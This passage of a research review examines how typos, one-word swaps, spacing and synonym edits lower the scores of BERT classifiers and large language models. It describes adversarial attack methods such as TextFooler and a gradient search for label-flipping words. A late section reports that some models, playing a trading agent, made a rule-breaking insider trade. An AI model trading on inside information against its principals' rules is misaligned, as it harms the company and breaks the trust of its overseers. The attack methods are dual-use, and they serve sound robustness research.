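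Edits after the first did surprisingly little further harm. A single character-level edit lowered BERT's score on question types by 15.8 points, and up to four lowered it by 18.3. If the effects of four edits had been independent, the drop would have been nearly 50 points. As with searched edits, some inputs may be more sensitive to edits than others, and some texts may not have had room for four edits of the same kind. The averages aren't enough to separate these explanations.

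The size of the losses is less certain than their order. In *Adv-BERT*, one typo in a random word lowered BERT's score on film reviews by about 7 points, roughly half the drop Moradi and Samwald found. Their paper describes the sentiment task as having five labels, although a clean score of 92 is more typical of the two-label version. In *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026), BERT lost 20.4 per cent of its clean accuracy on two-label film reviews and 23.7 per cent on MultiNLI, but only at a typo rate of 40 per cent.

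That study also suggests that tokenization is part of the cause. At the same typo rate, BERT's inputs grew by about 30 per cent in tokens, because the tokenizer split misspelled words. PIXEL, an encoder that processes an image of the text instead of tokens, lost only 3.5 and 7.2 per cent of its accuracy, and its inputs barely changed in length. The two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the tokenizer. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) also attribute the extra harm of character-level edits to tokenization. They found that a single such edit disturbs the token sequence far more than dropping a whole word does. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) cites a 2019 experiment in which misspellings hurt BERT much more than added or missing words did.

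### When one word is enough

Attacks that can change many words often succeed by changing only one. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2024) reran TextFooler against BERT and found that 49 per cent of its successful edits to film reviews, and 17 per cent of those to news items, changed a single word. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), most successful edits against BERT and RoBERTa also replaced just one word.

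The same words also changed the classifier's output in many cases. Inserting "online", for example, repeatedly made it label business news as technology. This matters for security because developers use such classifiers to filter misinformation and check chatbot output. Readers are less likely to notice a one-word change, and an attacker who already knows which words work needs far fewer queries to find a damaging edit.

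Xu and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the journal *Expert Systems* in 2025, define two scores for this weakness. They begin with D⁺, the training sentences that the classifier labels correctly, and V, its vocabulary. For a sentence x and a word w, they put w in place of each word of x in turn. The pair (x, w) counts as a flip if at least one of the resulting sentences gets a wrong label. Then

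κ(w) = (number of sentences in D⁺ that w flips) / |D⁺|

ρ = (number of pairs (x, w) that do not flip) / (|D⁺| × |V|)

Four sentences and a vocabulary of five words make 20 pairs, and if three of them flip, ρ is 85 per cent. It follows that ρ equals one minus the average of κ over the vocabulary.

BERT's ρ, the average share of vocabulary entries that cannot flip a text's label wherever they are placed, was 90.9 per cent on news topics and 83.8 per cent on film reviews. BERT has about 30,000 vocabulary entries, so roughly 2,700 of them could flip the label of an average news item if put in the right place. But ρ counts every flip against the classifier, even when the edit changes the correct answer, so a classifier with a ρ of 100 per cent would get those edited texts wrong if it had labelled the originals correctly.

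Words across the whole vocabulary can cause flips. The top 0.1 per cent of words, about 30 of them, can each flip up to 38.7 per cent of news items or 49.4 per cent of film reviews. But even if each of those words flipped every sentence, they would account for only about 1 per cent of all word-sentence pairs that produce a flip. Of all words, 95 per cent can flip at least 6.5 per cent of news items and 12.4 per cent of film reviews. Since nearly any new word can cause flips, the more likely cause is the removal of the old word, because the classification of some sentences probably depends on a single word.

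Testing every word in every position took 197 hours on one graphics processor for news and 115 for film reviews, so Xu and colleagues devised a shortcut:

1. Replace the word at position k with BERT's mask token, run the classifier, and compute the gradient gₖ of the correct label's log-probability with respect to the mask's vector.
2. Estimate the log-probability for every word w as log f(y | mask at k) + gₖ · (e_w − e_mask), where f(y | …) is the probability of the correct label y and e_w is the vector of w. One run per position covers the whole vocabulary.
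3. Test the substitutions on the classifier, lowest estimate first, and stop after a fixed number of failures in a row.
4. Test the words that have already flipped many other sentences with the same label, each in its most promising position, and stop by the same rule.

The shortcut can miss flips but cannot invent them, so it gives an upper bound on ρ.

Their attack takes the 50 words with the highest κ, tries them in different positions of a sentence, and keeps the flip that best preserves similarity and fluency. It succeeded on 82.7 per cent of BERT's correct answers on news and 93.5 per cent on film reviews, compared with 65.2 and 72.4 per cent for TextFooler without a one-word limit. (The original TextFooler results imply about 87 per cent on both. Xu and colleagues probably got less because they counted only edits with a sentence similarity above 0.8.)

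That threshold offers little protection, because Chiang and Lee found that even random common words usually pass it. The human check is more informative, with raters judging that the original label still applied to 87 per cent of the edited news items and 93 per cent of the edited film reviews. Given the success rates, roughly 72 per cent of correctly classified news items and 87 per cent of film reviews therefore had a one-word edit that changed BERT's label but not a human reader's. The strict version of TextFooler succeeded far less often because its edits had to preserve the meaning, while these only had to preserve the label. Mudryi and Ignatenko (2025) restricted replacements to synonyms and tested three encoders on Ukrainian text, where one-word swaps lowered accuracy by at most 12.6 points.

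### Training against one-word changes

Xu and colleagues then trained the classifiers further on edited sentences that kept their original labels. In half of each batch, they replaced one word with the substitute that was most damaging according to the gradient. The other half contained unedited sentences, sentences with random swaps, and sentences with words typical of a different label. The table averages their results across four datasets (news topics, two sets of film reviews and hate speech). DistilBERT is a smaller model trained to imitate BERT.

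| Measure (%) | BERT before | BERT after | DistilBERT before | DistilBERT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ on training sentences | 81.3 | 96.0 | 81.7 | 95.7 |
| ρ on test sentences | 78.8 | 87.6 | 77.9 | 86.3 |
| Success rate of the one-word attack | 87.6 | 57.2 | 85.6 | 64.5 |
| Clean accuracy | 89.1 | 88.7 | 88.0 | 87.4 |

The abstract reports that ρ improved by 14.6% for BERT and 13.9% for DistilBERT. These figures are percentage-point gains on training sentences, and the relative gains would be about 18% and 17%. On test sentences, ρ rose by 8.7 and 8.4 points. Random swaps without the gradient raised BERT's test ρ by 5.4 points, more than half of the full method's gain. The attack also remained effective, with a success rate against DistilBERT on film reviews of 73.2% before and 73.4% after.

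Some of the improvement may come from BERT ignoring words that should change its answer. The training uses the gradient to pick the most damaging replacement word regardless of meaning, so it can include a review in which "dreadful" has replaced "superb" and the label is still "positive". On film reviews, BERT's ρ reached 99.8 per cent on training sentences, so almost no single word in any position could change its answer. But the verdict of a short review often depends on one adjective, so some replacements should change the answer. On test reviews, ρ was 83.1 per cent and clean accuracy barely moved, which suggests that BERT still used such words on new text. The main experiments don't test edits that change the correct answer, which would show whether the defence made BERT ignore these words.

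Simpler training on edited text gives mixed results. Jin and colleagues retrained BERT on data that included successful TextFooler edits, but its accuracy on short film reviews under a new search for edits that fool it rose only from 11.5 to 18.7 per cent. Training seems to help more against noise that involves no such search. In *Beyond Clean Text* (2026), a Bangla version of BERT trained only on clean news lost 14.6 points from an F1 score of 68.9 on misspelled and badly transcribed text, and adding noisy transcripts to the training data made encoders markedly more robust.

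### Does further fine-tuning make a classifier more fragile?

Many developers start from a classifier that someone else has already fine-tuned. In *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) examined ten pairs of models from the sharing platform Hugging Face, each with an upstream classifier and a downstream one fine-tuned from it. They attacked every model with six methods, using 100 texts from each of four sentiment datasets, and compared the average attack success rates.

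In all eight pairs with a BERT-type architecture, the downstream model was easier to attack, by an average of 16.8 points. In the two pairs based on ELECTRA, a 2020 encoder, it was harder. The paper also gives an average rise of 12.6 points, which it attributes to fine-tuning in general in one place and to BERT models in another. If 12.6 is the average over all ten pairs, the downstream ELECTRA models were only about 4 points harder to attack on average.

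Qin and colleagues suggest that ELECTRA's pretraining explains the difference. BERT learned to restore hidden tokens, whereas ELECTRA learned to detect which tokens another network had replaced, and a word-substitution search also replaces tokens. They did not test this idea, and it fits their result poorly. Both models in an ELECTRA pair share the same pretraining, so it could explain why ELECTRA models start out robust, but not why another round of ordinary fine-tuning makes them more robust. The result also comes from only two pairs.

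The choice of models offers a simpler explanation. The test texts were all English sentiment data, but the models were built for many different tasks. The two largest losses, of more than 30 points each, occurred when an English hate-speech classifier became a Spanish harassment classifier and when a financial sentiment model became a model for environmental, social and governance topics. Both downstream models were further from the test material than the models they came from, and it isn't clear what a correct answer from them would be. Judging by their names, the ELECTRA pairs changed task less drastically, and one pair consists of two classifiers for suicidal content.

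Other experiments also suggest that architecture has no fixed effect on robustness. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) fine-tuned BERT on one dataset, either directly or after a first round of training on another. A gradient-based attack succeeded 25 per cent of the time after direct fine-tuning, 19 per cent when the first round used one dataset and 33 per cent when it used a different one. Under TextFooler, the dataset that had raised the success rate lowered it slightly, from 67 to 64 per cent. The same architecture can therefore become more or less robust, depending on the data and the attack. Tao and colleagues tested eight encoders with six kinds of pretraining and found that they reacted differently to noise at first, but nearly alike after brief further training on matching texts. They measured sentence vectors rather than classifiers, but their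 result suggests that later training can remove differences left by pretraining.

When an attack on a text succeeded against the upstream model, an attack on the same text also succeeded against the downstream model 78.6 per cent of the time, compared with 58.2 per cent for texts in general. (The introduction gives 71.3 instead of 78.6.) Fragility therefore depends partly on the text and can persist after the model's weights change, although the two models in each pair are closely related.

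### Newer encoders

The evidence on encoders mostly comes from models released between 2018 and 2020. Recent studies still use them. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow, 2025) tested BERT and RoBERTa alongside a T5 model, and *SEP-Attack* (2026) targeted BERT and two older kinds of network.

TextFooler also lowered the accuracy of DeBERTa, a later and more accurate encoder from Microsoft, much as it had lowered BERT's. In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025), DeBERTa's accuracy on short film reviews fell from 90.7 to 9.9 per cent under TextFooler. On another set of film reviews, the best of seven defences kept accuracy at 55.0 per cent under the same attack, compared with 8.6 per cent without a defence.

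Results for ModernBERT, a redesign of BERT from late 2024, are few and indirect. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) tested it on paraphrased statements, not on small edits. *Modeling the Attack* (2025) tested small edits on a ModernBERT model that separates human from AI-written text. The detector scored about 0.998 under simple character-level edits and 0.962 under synonym replacement, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. When the researchers mixed several kinds of word-level edit and allowed false alarms on only 1 per cent of human texts, it caught 53 per cent of the AI-written ones. This detector had been trained on edited texts, so an ordinary fine-tuned ModernBERT might well do worse.

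## How do small edits affect GPT-style models?

Occasional typos typically lower a prompted GPT-style model's score by a few per cent, and dense typos can lower its score on school mathematics by a third. Layout changes often have no effect, but some can halve a model's score. Unlike the BERT classifiers in the previous section, these models usually write their answers as text, so an edit can also lower their scores by making them answer in a form that the scoring program can't parse. This explains some of the largest drops.

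### Typing errors

Many typo experiments scatter random letter changes over a text. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, instead built MulTypo, a program that imitates a person at a physical keyboard. It works as follows:

1. The user sets a typo rate. At 10 per cent, a text of 20 words gets two typos.
2. The program draws a word with a probability proportional to the square root of its length, so a nine-letter word is one and a half times as likely to be drawn as a four-letter one. It skips digits and number words such as "three", since damage to these could change the correct answer.
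3. It draws a position within the word. It never picks the first letter, and it picks the last letter twice as often as the second, because real typos rarely fall at the start of a word.
4. It makes one of four slips. It replaces a letter with its left or right neighbour on the keyboard ("ideaa" for "ideas"), adds a neighbouring letter ("greenm"), drops a letter ("coorless"), or swaps two adjacent letters that a touch typist would hit with different hands ("furioulsy"). Added letters make up 15 per cent of the slips and the other kinds 28 per cent each.
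5. It halves the weight of the word it has just damaged, so that the next typo will probably fall elsewhere, and repeats the process until it reaches the target.

At least 15 people per language judged whether the edited sentences looked natural. On average, the English raters accepted 10.0 of 15 sentences from MulTypo and 4.8 of 15 from a program that makes the same four kinds of slip but ignores the keyboard. MulTypo scored higher in 11 of the 12 languages, all except Arabic.

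Zhao and colleagues then tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of nine open models, 18 in total: Gemma 3 (1, 4 and 12 billion parameters), Qwen3 (1.7, 4 and 8 billion) and OLMo 2 (1, 7 and 13 billion). Base versions only continue text, while instruction-tuned versions are further trained to follow requests. The prompts normally included three worked examples, and the researchers added typos to the test material but not to the instructions.

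The effect of the typos depended on the task. A typo rate of 10 per cent barely changed the instruction-tuned Qwen models' average score on judging whether one sentence follows from another. On reading comprehension, the same rate lowered the average from just over 50 to about 45. On school mathematics, the average fell from around 40 on clean text to around 27 at a typo rate of 70 per cent. Zhao and colleagues conclude that tasks requiring reasoning are the most vulnerable.

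Guessing complicates that conclusion because the sentence task has only three possible answers. Random guessing gets about a third of its items right but almost never solves a mathematics problem. For the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B, raising the typo rate from 10 to 70 per cent lowered the sentence score from 55.8 to 43.2 and the mathematics score from 53.8 to 38.8. After subtracting the score expected from guessing, the sentence score fell by more than half and the mathematics score by just over a quarter.

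For the same model, the effect of a given typo rate depended heavily on the kind of typo. At a rate of 70 per cent, it scored 38.8 on mathematics with MulTypo's typos, 16.4 with typos taken from Wikipedia's edit history, and 12.0 with typos that ignore the keyboard layout. According to the paper, MulTypo's effect generally lies between those of the other two methods, but at this rate MulTypo did the least harm on all five tasks. Some of the Wikipedia typos replace a word with another that has a different meaning, which may account for part of the gap.

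Larger models generally lost less of their score when the text contained typos. At a typo rate of 10 per cent, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9 per cent of its clean score and the largest lost 3.7 per cent. For OLMo, the loss fell from 9.5 per cent in the smallest model to about 4 per cent in the largest. The Qwen models showed no trend with size, with losses of 5.7, 8.2 and 5.7 per cent from smallest to largest.

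Instruction tuning raised scores, but they still fell when the text was misspelled. On mathematics, the tuned Gemma models' scores dropped from around 48 to 33 at a misspelling rate of 40 per cent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that tuning may make models more brittle, because the tuned versions often lost at least as many points as the base versions. This is weak evidence, since a model that starts with a higher score has more points to lose. Adding three worked examples to the prompt improved the scores of Gemma and Qwen, but the gap between clean and misspelled text stayed about the same.

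Results also varied widely between the languages included in these averages. With typos in 10 per cent of words, Gemma's average score rose from 56.4 to 57.5 in English and fell from 57.3 to 50.5 in Russian. Qwen lost 17.5 per cent of its score in Bengali. It also lost a larger share of its score in English (5.6 per cent) than in French, German, Russian or Arabic, although the paper describes English as consistently the most robust language.

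### Larger models and other kinds of edit

The biggest model in that study has 13 billion parameters. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 along with six open models from the Llama and Qwen families. Their program takes a public benchmark, applies one kind of edit to all its questions, runs the model on the original and edited versions, and compares the scores. It has 15 kinds of edit in four groups:

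- Word-level edits: typos, deleted function words such as "of" and "the", merged or split words, and two kinds of extra spacing.
- Padding: five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the text.
- Added text: a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrases written by GPT-4o, which change the vocabulary, the syntax or both.

The table shows each model's average accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks, without worked examples, and how many points it lost with five of the edits. A minus sign marks a gain.

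| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Typos | Function words deleted | Runs of extra spaces | Quotation marks | New vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 9.3 | 8.3 | 4.5 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.1 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 5.9 | 1.2 | 16.5 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 6.8 | 2.5 | 7.2 | 0.6 |
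| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 5.6 | 10.5 | −1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.3 | 6.2 | 9.4 | 21.6 | −2.7 |

Typos lowered every model's accuracy by 4 to 9 points. The default setting gives each word a 50 per cent chance of a typo, so these are not small edits. That rate is closer to MulTypo's heavier rates than to its lightest. Claude Opus 4.5 lost only about a twentieth of its accuracy on this text. GPT-5 lost as much as the smallest Qwen model, but Romanou and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning, so it may do better in its normal setting.

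The accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B fell fairly steadily as the number of typos grew, but it rose and fell irregularly with extra spaces and line breaks. Combining two kinds of edit could reduce accuracy much more than either alone. On MMLU, a broad test of school and university knowledge, some pairs of edits lowered Qwen3 8B's score by up to 45 per cent, and the result depended on which edit came first.

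The paper's headline figure is that average performance can fall by about 21 per cent. This comes from the worst case among eight models and 15 edits, in which putting quotation marks around the text lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 43.5 to 21.9 per cent. That is a loss of 21.6 percentage points, or about half the model's original score. Averaged over the most harmful edit in each of the four groups, the loss was 11.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 5.1 for GPT-5 and 2.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. Typical edits caused smaller losses.

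The edits seem fair. Romanou and colleagues count an edit as acceptable if the correct answer stays the same and the question still contains everything needed to reach it. GPT-5 checked 2,400 questions altered by the four types of word-level edit most likely to fail this test, and rejected five. Three human experts checked a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 94 per cent of the time. The few failures came from damage to phrases like "greater than".

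### When the answer comes out in the wrong form

When putting quotation marks around a question halves a model's score, a likely explanation is that the model stopped giving its answer in the required form, since the marks don't make the question harder to understand. The scoring program in Brittlebench accepts only a letter inside a marked answer field, so a model that leaves out the field gets no credit even if it names the correct option.

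The scores of Llama 3.1 8B fit this explanation. Confusion about the questions should push a model's accuracy towards that of random guessing, which is a little under 25 per cent on these benchmarks. The model's 21.9 per cent is below that, and when the prompt included worked examples, its accuracy fell from 33.1 per cent without the quotation marks to 10.7 per cent with them.

In an experiment on a proposed remedy, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025, *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models*) changed the spacing of multiple-choice prompts, for example by adding a space after "Answer:". Llama 3.2 3B's score on a test of common sense fell from 62.1 to 34.3 per cent, and Gemma 3 1B's fell from 43.0 per cent to zero. Picking letters at random would get some questions right, so Gemma almost certainly wasn't producing option letters in the expected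 place.

Token-constraint decoding addresses this problem by subtracting a penalty, at each step of writing, from the probability of every token that isn't on a list of permitted answers, such as the option letters. It then adds up the adjusted values over several steps and outputs the token with the highest total, without changing the model's weights. Combined with an instruction that names the permitted answers, the method brought Llama 3.2 3B back to 56.1 per cent and Gemma 3 1B to over 40 per cent.

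So the models could still find many of the correct answers despite the odd spacing, and the main problem was extracting them. However, the remedy needs a complete list of permitted answers in advance, so it doesn't work for open questions. Yao and colleagues also tested it only on small models. It can't help when a misspelling in the question has led the model to choose the wrong option.

Open-ended tasks have format problems too. Romanou and colleagues tried their edits on HumanEval, a set of code-completion exercises. Word-level edits lowered the score of Qwen3 32B from 37.2 to 0.9 per cent and that of Llama 3.3 70B from 47.6 to 1.8 per cent. The models copied the damaged words into their programs, writing "numbe r" where the code needed "number", and a program with a broken variable name doesn't run. Ismailov and Asanova's models mostly passed their tests even when many words were removed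 from a problem description, but the code doesn't have to contain those missing words.

On mathematics problems, padding cut Qwen3 32B's score from 65.1 to 20.5 per cent but lowered Llama 3.3 70B's by only 4.5 points. Adding a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase raised Llama's score by 11.8 points on average. The score on the clean prompt may have understated the model's ability, since it's hard to believe that such additions improve arithmetic this much.

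Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step before answering raised its accuracy but gave little extra protection against edits, even though reasoning gives a model a chance to work out what a misspelled word means. Romanou and colleagues tested this with three damaging word-level edits, which lowered accuracy from 92.0 to 89.2 per cent without written reasoning and from 93.0 to 90.6 per cent with it. Reasoning reduced the loss by 0.41 points, or about 15 per cent (the paper gives 17). A judge model also rated the reasoning itself as slightly worse after an edit.

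Those losses are smaller than the ones in the table, where the same three edits lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 5.1 points. The reasoning analysis left out questions for which the program couldn't extract an answer, which may explain part of the difference. It also pooled all questions instead of giving each benchmark equal weight, so the two effects can't be separated.

### Synonyms and sentence structure

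Romanou and colleagues found that rewording a question with new vocabulary lowered most models' scores by less than a point. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect. They tested 23 models on MMLU, on questions about Wikipedia passages (SQuAD) and on open questions about medical cases (AMEGA). They used Llama 3.3 70B to make two edited versions of each test. One replaced words with synonyms, and the other changed the grammar of sentences but kept the words, for example by turning an active sentence into a passive one.

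Replacing words with synonyms lowered MMLU accuracy by an average of 7.7 points, while changing the grammar lowered it by 1.6. GPT-5 nano lost the most from synonyms, at 10.2 points, and GPT-5 mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B each lost a little over 9. The gap was narrower on the other two tests. SQuAD scores fell by 3.4 points with synonyms and 2.7 with grammar changes, and AMEGA scores fell by 1.3 and 0.5 points out of 50. Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on familiar words than on an abstract grasp of grammar.

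However, their example suggests that some synonyms changed what the question tests. The original asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others, and the correct option is "Hierarchy of needs". The edited version changes that option to "Ladder of necessities" and changes "Expectancy-value" to "Anticipation-benefit". Both original phrases are names of theories, and a psychology student who knew them well might hesitate over the new versions. The rewriting model was instructed to keep technical terms, but evidently it didn't always do so.

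All 20 models that scored above 50 per cent on the original MMLU lost roughly 10 to 15 per cent of their score, much as they would if bad synonyms had spoiled roughly the same tenth of the questions for every model. Brittlebench also supports this explanation. Llama 3.3 70B lost 9.3 points to synonyms on MMLU in the study by Kostić and colleagues, but only 0.8 points across Brittlebench's six tests, which include MMLU. GPT-4o wrote Brittlebench's paraphrases, and human raters gave about 98 per cent of them one of the top two marks for quality. The other five tests may explain some of the difference, but the quality of the synonyms probably matters more.

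Kostić and colleagues also report that larger models lost more points on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss. Much of this correlation arises because the weakest models already scored so low that they had few points to lose. On the original questions, Gemma 3 270M scored 13.3 per cent, which is below chance, and Llama 3.2 1B scored 25.7 per cent. Llama 3.2 3B and the much larger Qwen3 235B lost similar shares of their original scores, 12.1 and 11.0 per cent. On SQuAD and AMEGA, larger models lost less. Together with the results for typos, this makes it likely that larger models are less affected by small edits, though small edits still affect them.

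### Separating wording from difficulty

A model's results vary for two reasons that a single accuracy figure mixes together: some questions are harder than others, and the same question can come out right in one wording and wrong in another. Romanou and colleagues separate the two. They put a model's results in a grid with a row for each question and a column for each version of the wording, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If pᵢ is the share of versions in which the model answers question i correctly, then

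V_item = the variance of pᵢ across questions

V_prompt = the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over all questions

Π = V_prompt / (V_item + V_prompt)

The brittleness score Π is the share of the variance that comes from wording, V_prompt. A question that the model always gets right, or always gets wrong, adds nothing to V_prompt. Suppose there are four questions in four versions each, and the model answers them correctly in 4, 4, 2 and 0 versions. Only the third question adds to V_prompt, which is 0.25 / 4 = 0.0625. The variance between questions, V_item, is 0.172, so Π is 0.0625 / (0.0625 + 0.172), or 27 per cent. A model's overall score is calculated by adding up the variances from all benchmarks before dividing.

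Wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most open models and more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. When the researchers combined all models' results, wording accounted for over half of the variance on MMLU and on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

Wording can account for half of the variance in a model's results while affecting only a few of its answers. For example, a strong model that always answers 96 out of 100 questions correctly and gets the other four right in half of the versions has a Π of 51 per cent. A weaker model that always gets 60 right and 20 wrong, and gets the remaining 20 right in half of the versions, has a Π of only 24 per cent, although wording affects five times as many of its answers. The strong model has a higher Π because its results differ so little from question to question. V_prompt on its own is a better guide to how often edits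 change the outcome.

The wording component, V_prompt, also includes effects that have little to do with the individual question. Romanou and colleagues ran each version once, so any randomness in a model's output counts as sensitivity to wording, and they therefore call their estimate an upper bound. An edit that makes a model answer in the wrong form on nearly every question would also raise V_prompt, because the formula has no separate term for edits that lower all scores alike. Romanou and colleagues also point out that harsher edits would raise every model's sensitivity score.

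They also found that a single kind of edit changes the ranking of models in 63 per cent of cases. This figure covers only the six open models and counts any change of order, including a swap between two neighbours. Before any edit, the two Llama models with 70 billion parameters were less than two points apart on average, so a small change in scores can reorder them. Without worked examples, the average correlation between the old and new rankings was above 0.8 for most edits. A single swap between neighbours gives a correlation of 0.94. Quotation marks and line breaks changed the rankings more, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.63.

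Kostić and colleagues tested 23 models of very different ability and found that synonym changes hardly affected their ranking on MMLU. Kendall's τ between the rankings before and after the changes was 0.98, which means that about three of the 253 pairs of models changed order. On SQuAD and AMEGA, τ was 0.87 after changes in grammar, so about 16 pairs changed order. Small edits can therefore change which of two similar models scores higher, but they rarely put a weak model above a strong one.

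### A study that found models robust

Joshi (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, reaches a more favourable conclusion, finding that performance was stable or improved in 151 of 270 cases (56 per cent). The study tested a GPT model, a Llama model and the encoder BlueBERT on judging the sentiment of tweets and identifying the type of disease in a medical abstract. The GPT and Llama models, which are decoders, also answered questions about medical notes. Joshi edited the texts by adding typos, replacing words with ones that sound alike ("heel" for "heal") or deleting words, each at three levels of intensity.

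The 270 cases come from 72 experiments. Joshi tested eight combinations of model and task with nine kinds of damage each, scored every experiment with three or four measures, such as accuracy and recall, and counted each measure as a case. With only one measure per experiment, 40 of the 72 were stable or improved, the same proportion as in the 270 cases. Without BlueBERT, the two decoders were stable or improved in 107 of 198 cases, or 54 per cent.

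Differences in edit strength can't explain why Joshi's result sounds better than the others. The typos garbled 20 to 50 per cent of the letters in each chosen word, and the highest setting for typos and deletions was 50 per cent. Deletion did the most harm, as expected, since it removes information. Only 8 of 24 results were stable or improved after deletion, compared with 32 of 48 for typos and sound-alike words.

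The effect of small edits varied greatly by task. The GPT model's results were stable or improved in 28 of 36 cases on medical abstracts, but in only 8 of 36 on tweets. In nine of the tweet cases, the score fell by more than half. Tweets are short, so the model has less undamaged text from which to recover the meaning.

But the studies disagree mostly because they count results differently. Joshi calls a result stable if it falls by less than 5 per cent of the original score. By this rule, 75 of Brittlebench's 120 averages, which cover eight models and 15 edits tested without worked examples, are stable or improved. That is 62.5 per cent, a higher share than in the health study. The two sets of results are quite compatible, but Romanou and colleagues emphasise the largest losses, while Joshi emphasises the share of small ones.

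Some of the improvements in the health study are also less reassuring than they seem. One abstract describes gallbladder cancer and is labelled "digestive system disease" in the dataset. The model answered "neoplasm", meaning a tumour, which is also correct. When an edit garbled words such as "carcinoma" and "cancer", the model switched to the expected label, so the score rose because the model could no longer detect that the text was about cancer. The question-answering task has a similar weakness. Joshi scored each answer by how many words it shared with a reference answer, and a changed answer can share more words without being more correct.

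### Edits that change a decision

The tests above all used questions with a known answer. Another experiment tested whether small edits change what a model decides to do. Researchers had seven models each play a trading agent for a struggling company. The agent receives a tip about a coming merger and a warning that management would disapprove of trading on inside information. The researchers recorded how often each model broke the rules and made the trade. They compared a published version of this scenario with 36 variations, which changed the names of people and companies, the wording, the punctuation and layout, or the whole text.

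GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4 always refused to make the rule-breaking trade. DeepSeek V3.1, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3 235B often made it, and the rate depended heavily on the version of the prompt. Llama 3.3 70B made the trade in 88 per cent of runs when its employer was called Phoenix Asset Management, 77 per cent for WhiteStone Inc, 53 per cent for Granite Capital and 43 per cent for Meridian Partners. Across all versions, its highest and lowest rates differed by 88.7 percentage points.

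The models chose with some randomness, at a temperature of 0.7, so their decisions would vary even without an edit. To account for this, the researchers ran each version 300 times. A rate near 50 per cent then has a standard error of about 3 points, and if all 37 versions had the same underlying rate, the highest and lowest results would typically differ by about 12 points. The researchers also ran the original scenario six times, with 300 trials each, and the results varied much less than they did between versions. Chance can't explain a gap of 45 points between company names, let alone one of 88.7 points.

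Some of the edits may not have been trivial. One full rewrite changed a surprise merger to a major acquisition and a 7 per cent loss to an 8 per cent loss, which might matter to a trader. Changing the company names is a cleaner test, because nothing else in the scenario depends on them. But this is a single scenario, and the models may have been unusually close to switching between trading and refusing.

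The three models that always refused can't show any sensitivity on this measure, because no variation raised their rate above zero. Their consistency here doesn't carry over to other tasks. GPT-5 refused under every wording of the scenario, but it lost more than 9 points to typos in Brittlebench. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are the newest commercial models in these experiments, and both date from 2025, so the figures may not hold for the models that have since replaced them.

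## Are GPT-style models more robust than BERT-style models?

On the evidence so far, small GPT-style and BERT-style models are about equally robust to edits when researchers fine-tune them in the same way. Much larger GPT-style models do better on some tasks, but they differ from BERT in size, training data and method of use as well as in architecture. Some of the studies that find one style more robust also rely on scores that make weak models look better than they are.

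### The study that ranked GPT-2 first

*On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models* (Neerudu, Oota and colleagues, 2023) compared how eight kinds of edit affected BERT, GPT-2 and T5 on GLUE, a standard collection of English language tasks. Four of the edits removed the nouns, the verbs, the first word or the last word. The others swapped words, added irrelevant words, replaced one character in ten, or switched the gender of words. The paper ranked GPT-2 first, T5 second and BERT last on relative robustness, which is a model's score on the edited text divided by its score on the unedited text.

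The most striking gap came from character changes on MRPC, where the model judges whether two sentences are paraphrases. Relative robustness was 0.97 for GPT-2 and 0.43 for BERT. The table shows scores after the edit for five tasks, calculated by multiplying relative robustness by the clean score. Scores are correlations for CoLA and STS-B and accuracy for the other three.

| Task | BERT: clean → edited (ratio) | GPT-2: clean → edited (ratio) | T5: clean → edited (ratio) |
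|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 0.831 → 0.36 (0.43) | 0.721 → 0.70 (0.97) | 0.859 → 0.56 (0.65) |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 0.888 → 0.78 (0.88) | 0.877 → 0.83 (0.95) | 0.887 → 0.83 (0.94) |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.935 → 0.79 (0.84) | 0.913 → 0.79 (0.86) | 0.936 → 0.79 (0.84) |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 0.849 → 0.49 (0.58) | 0.702 → 0.37 (0.52) | 0.864 → 0.49 (0.57) |
| Grammaticality (CoLA) | 0.564 → 0.08 (0.14) | 0.417 → 0.12 (0.29) | 0.489 → 0.14 (0.29) |

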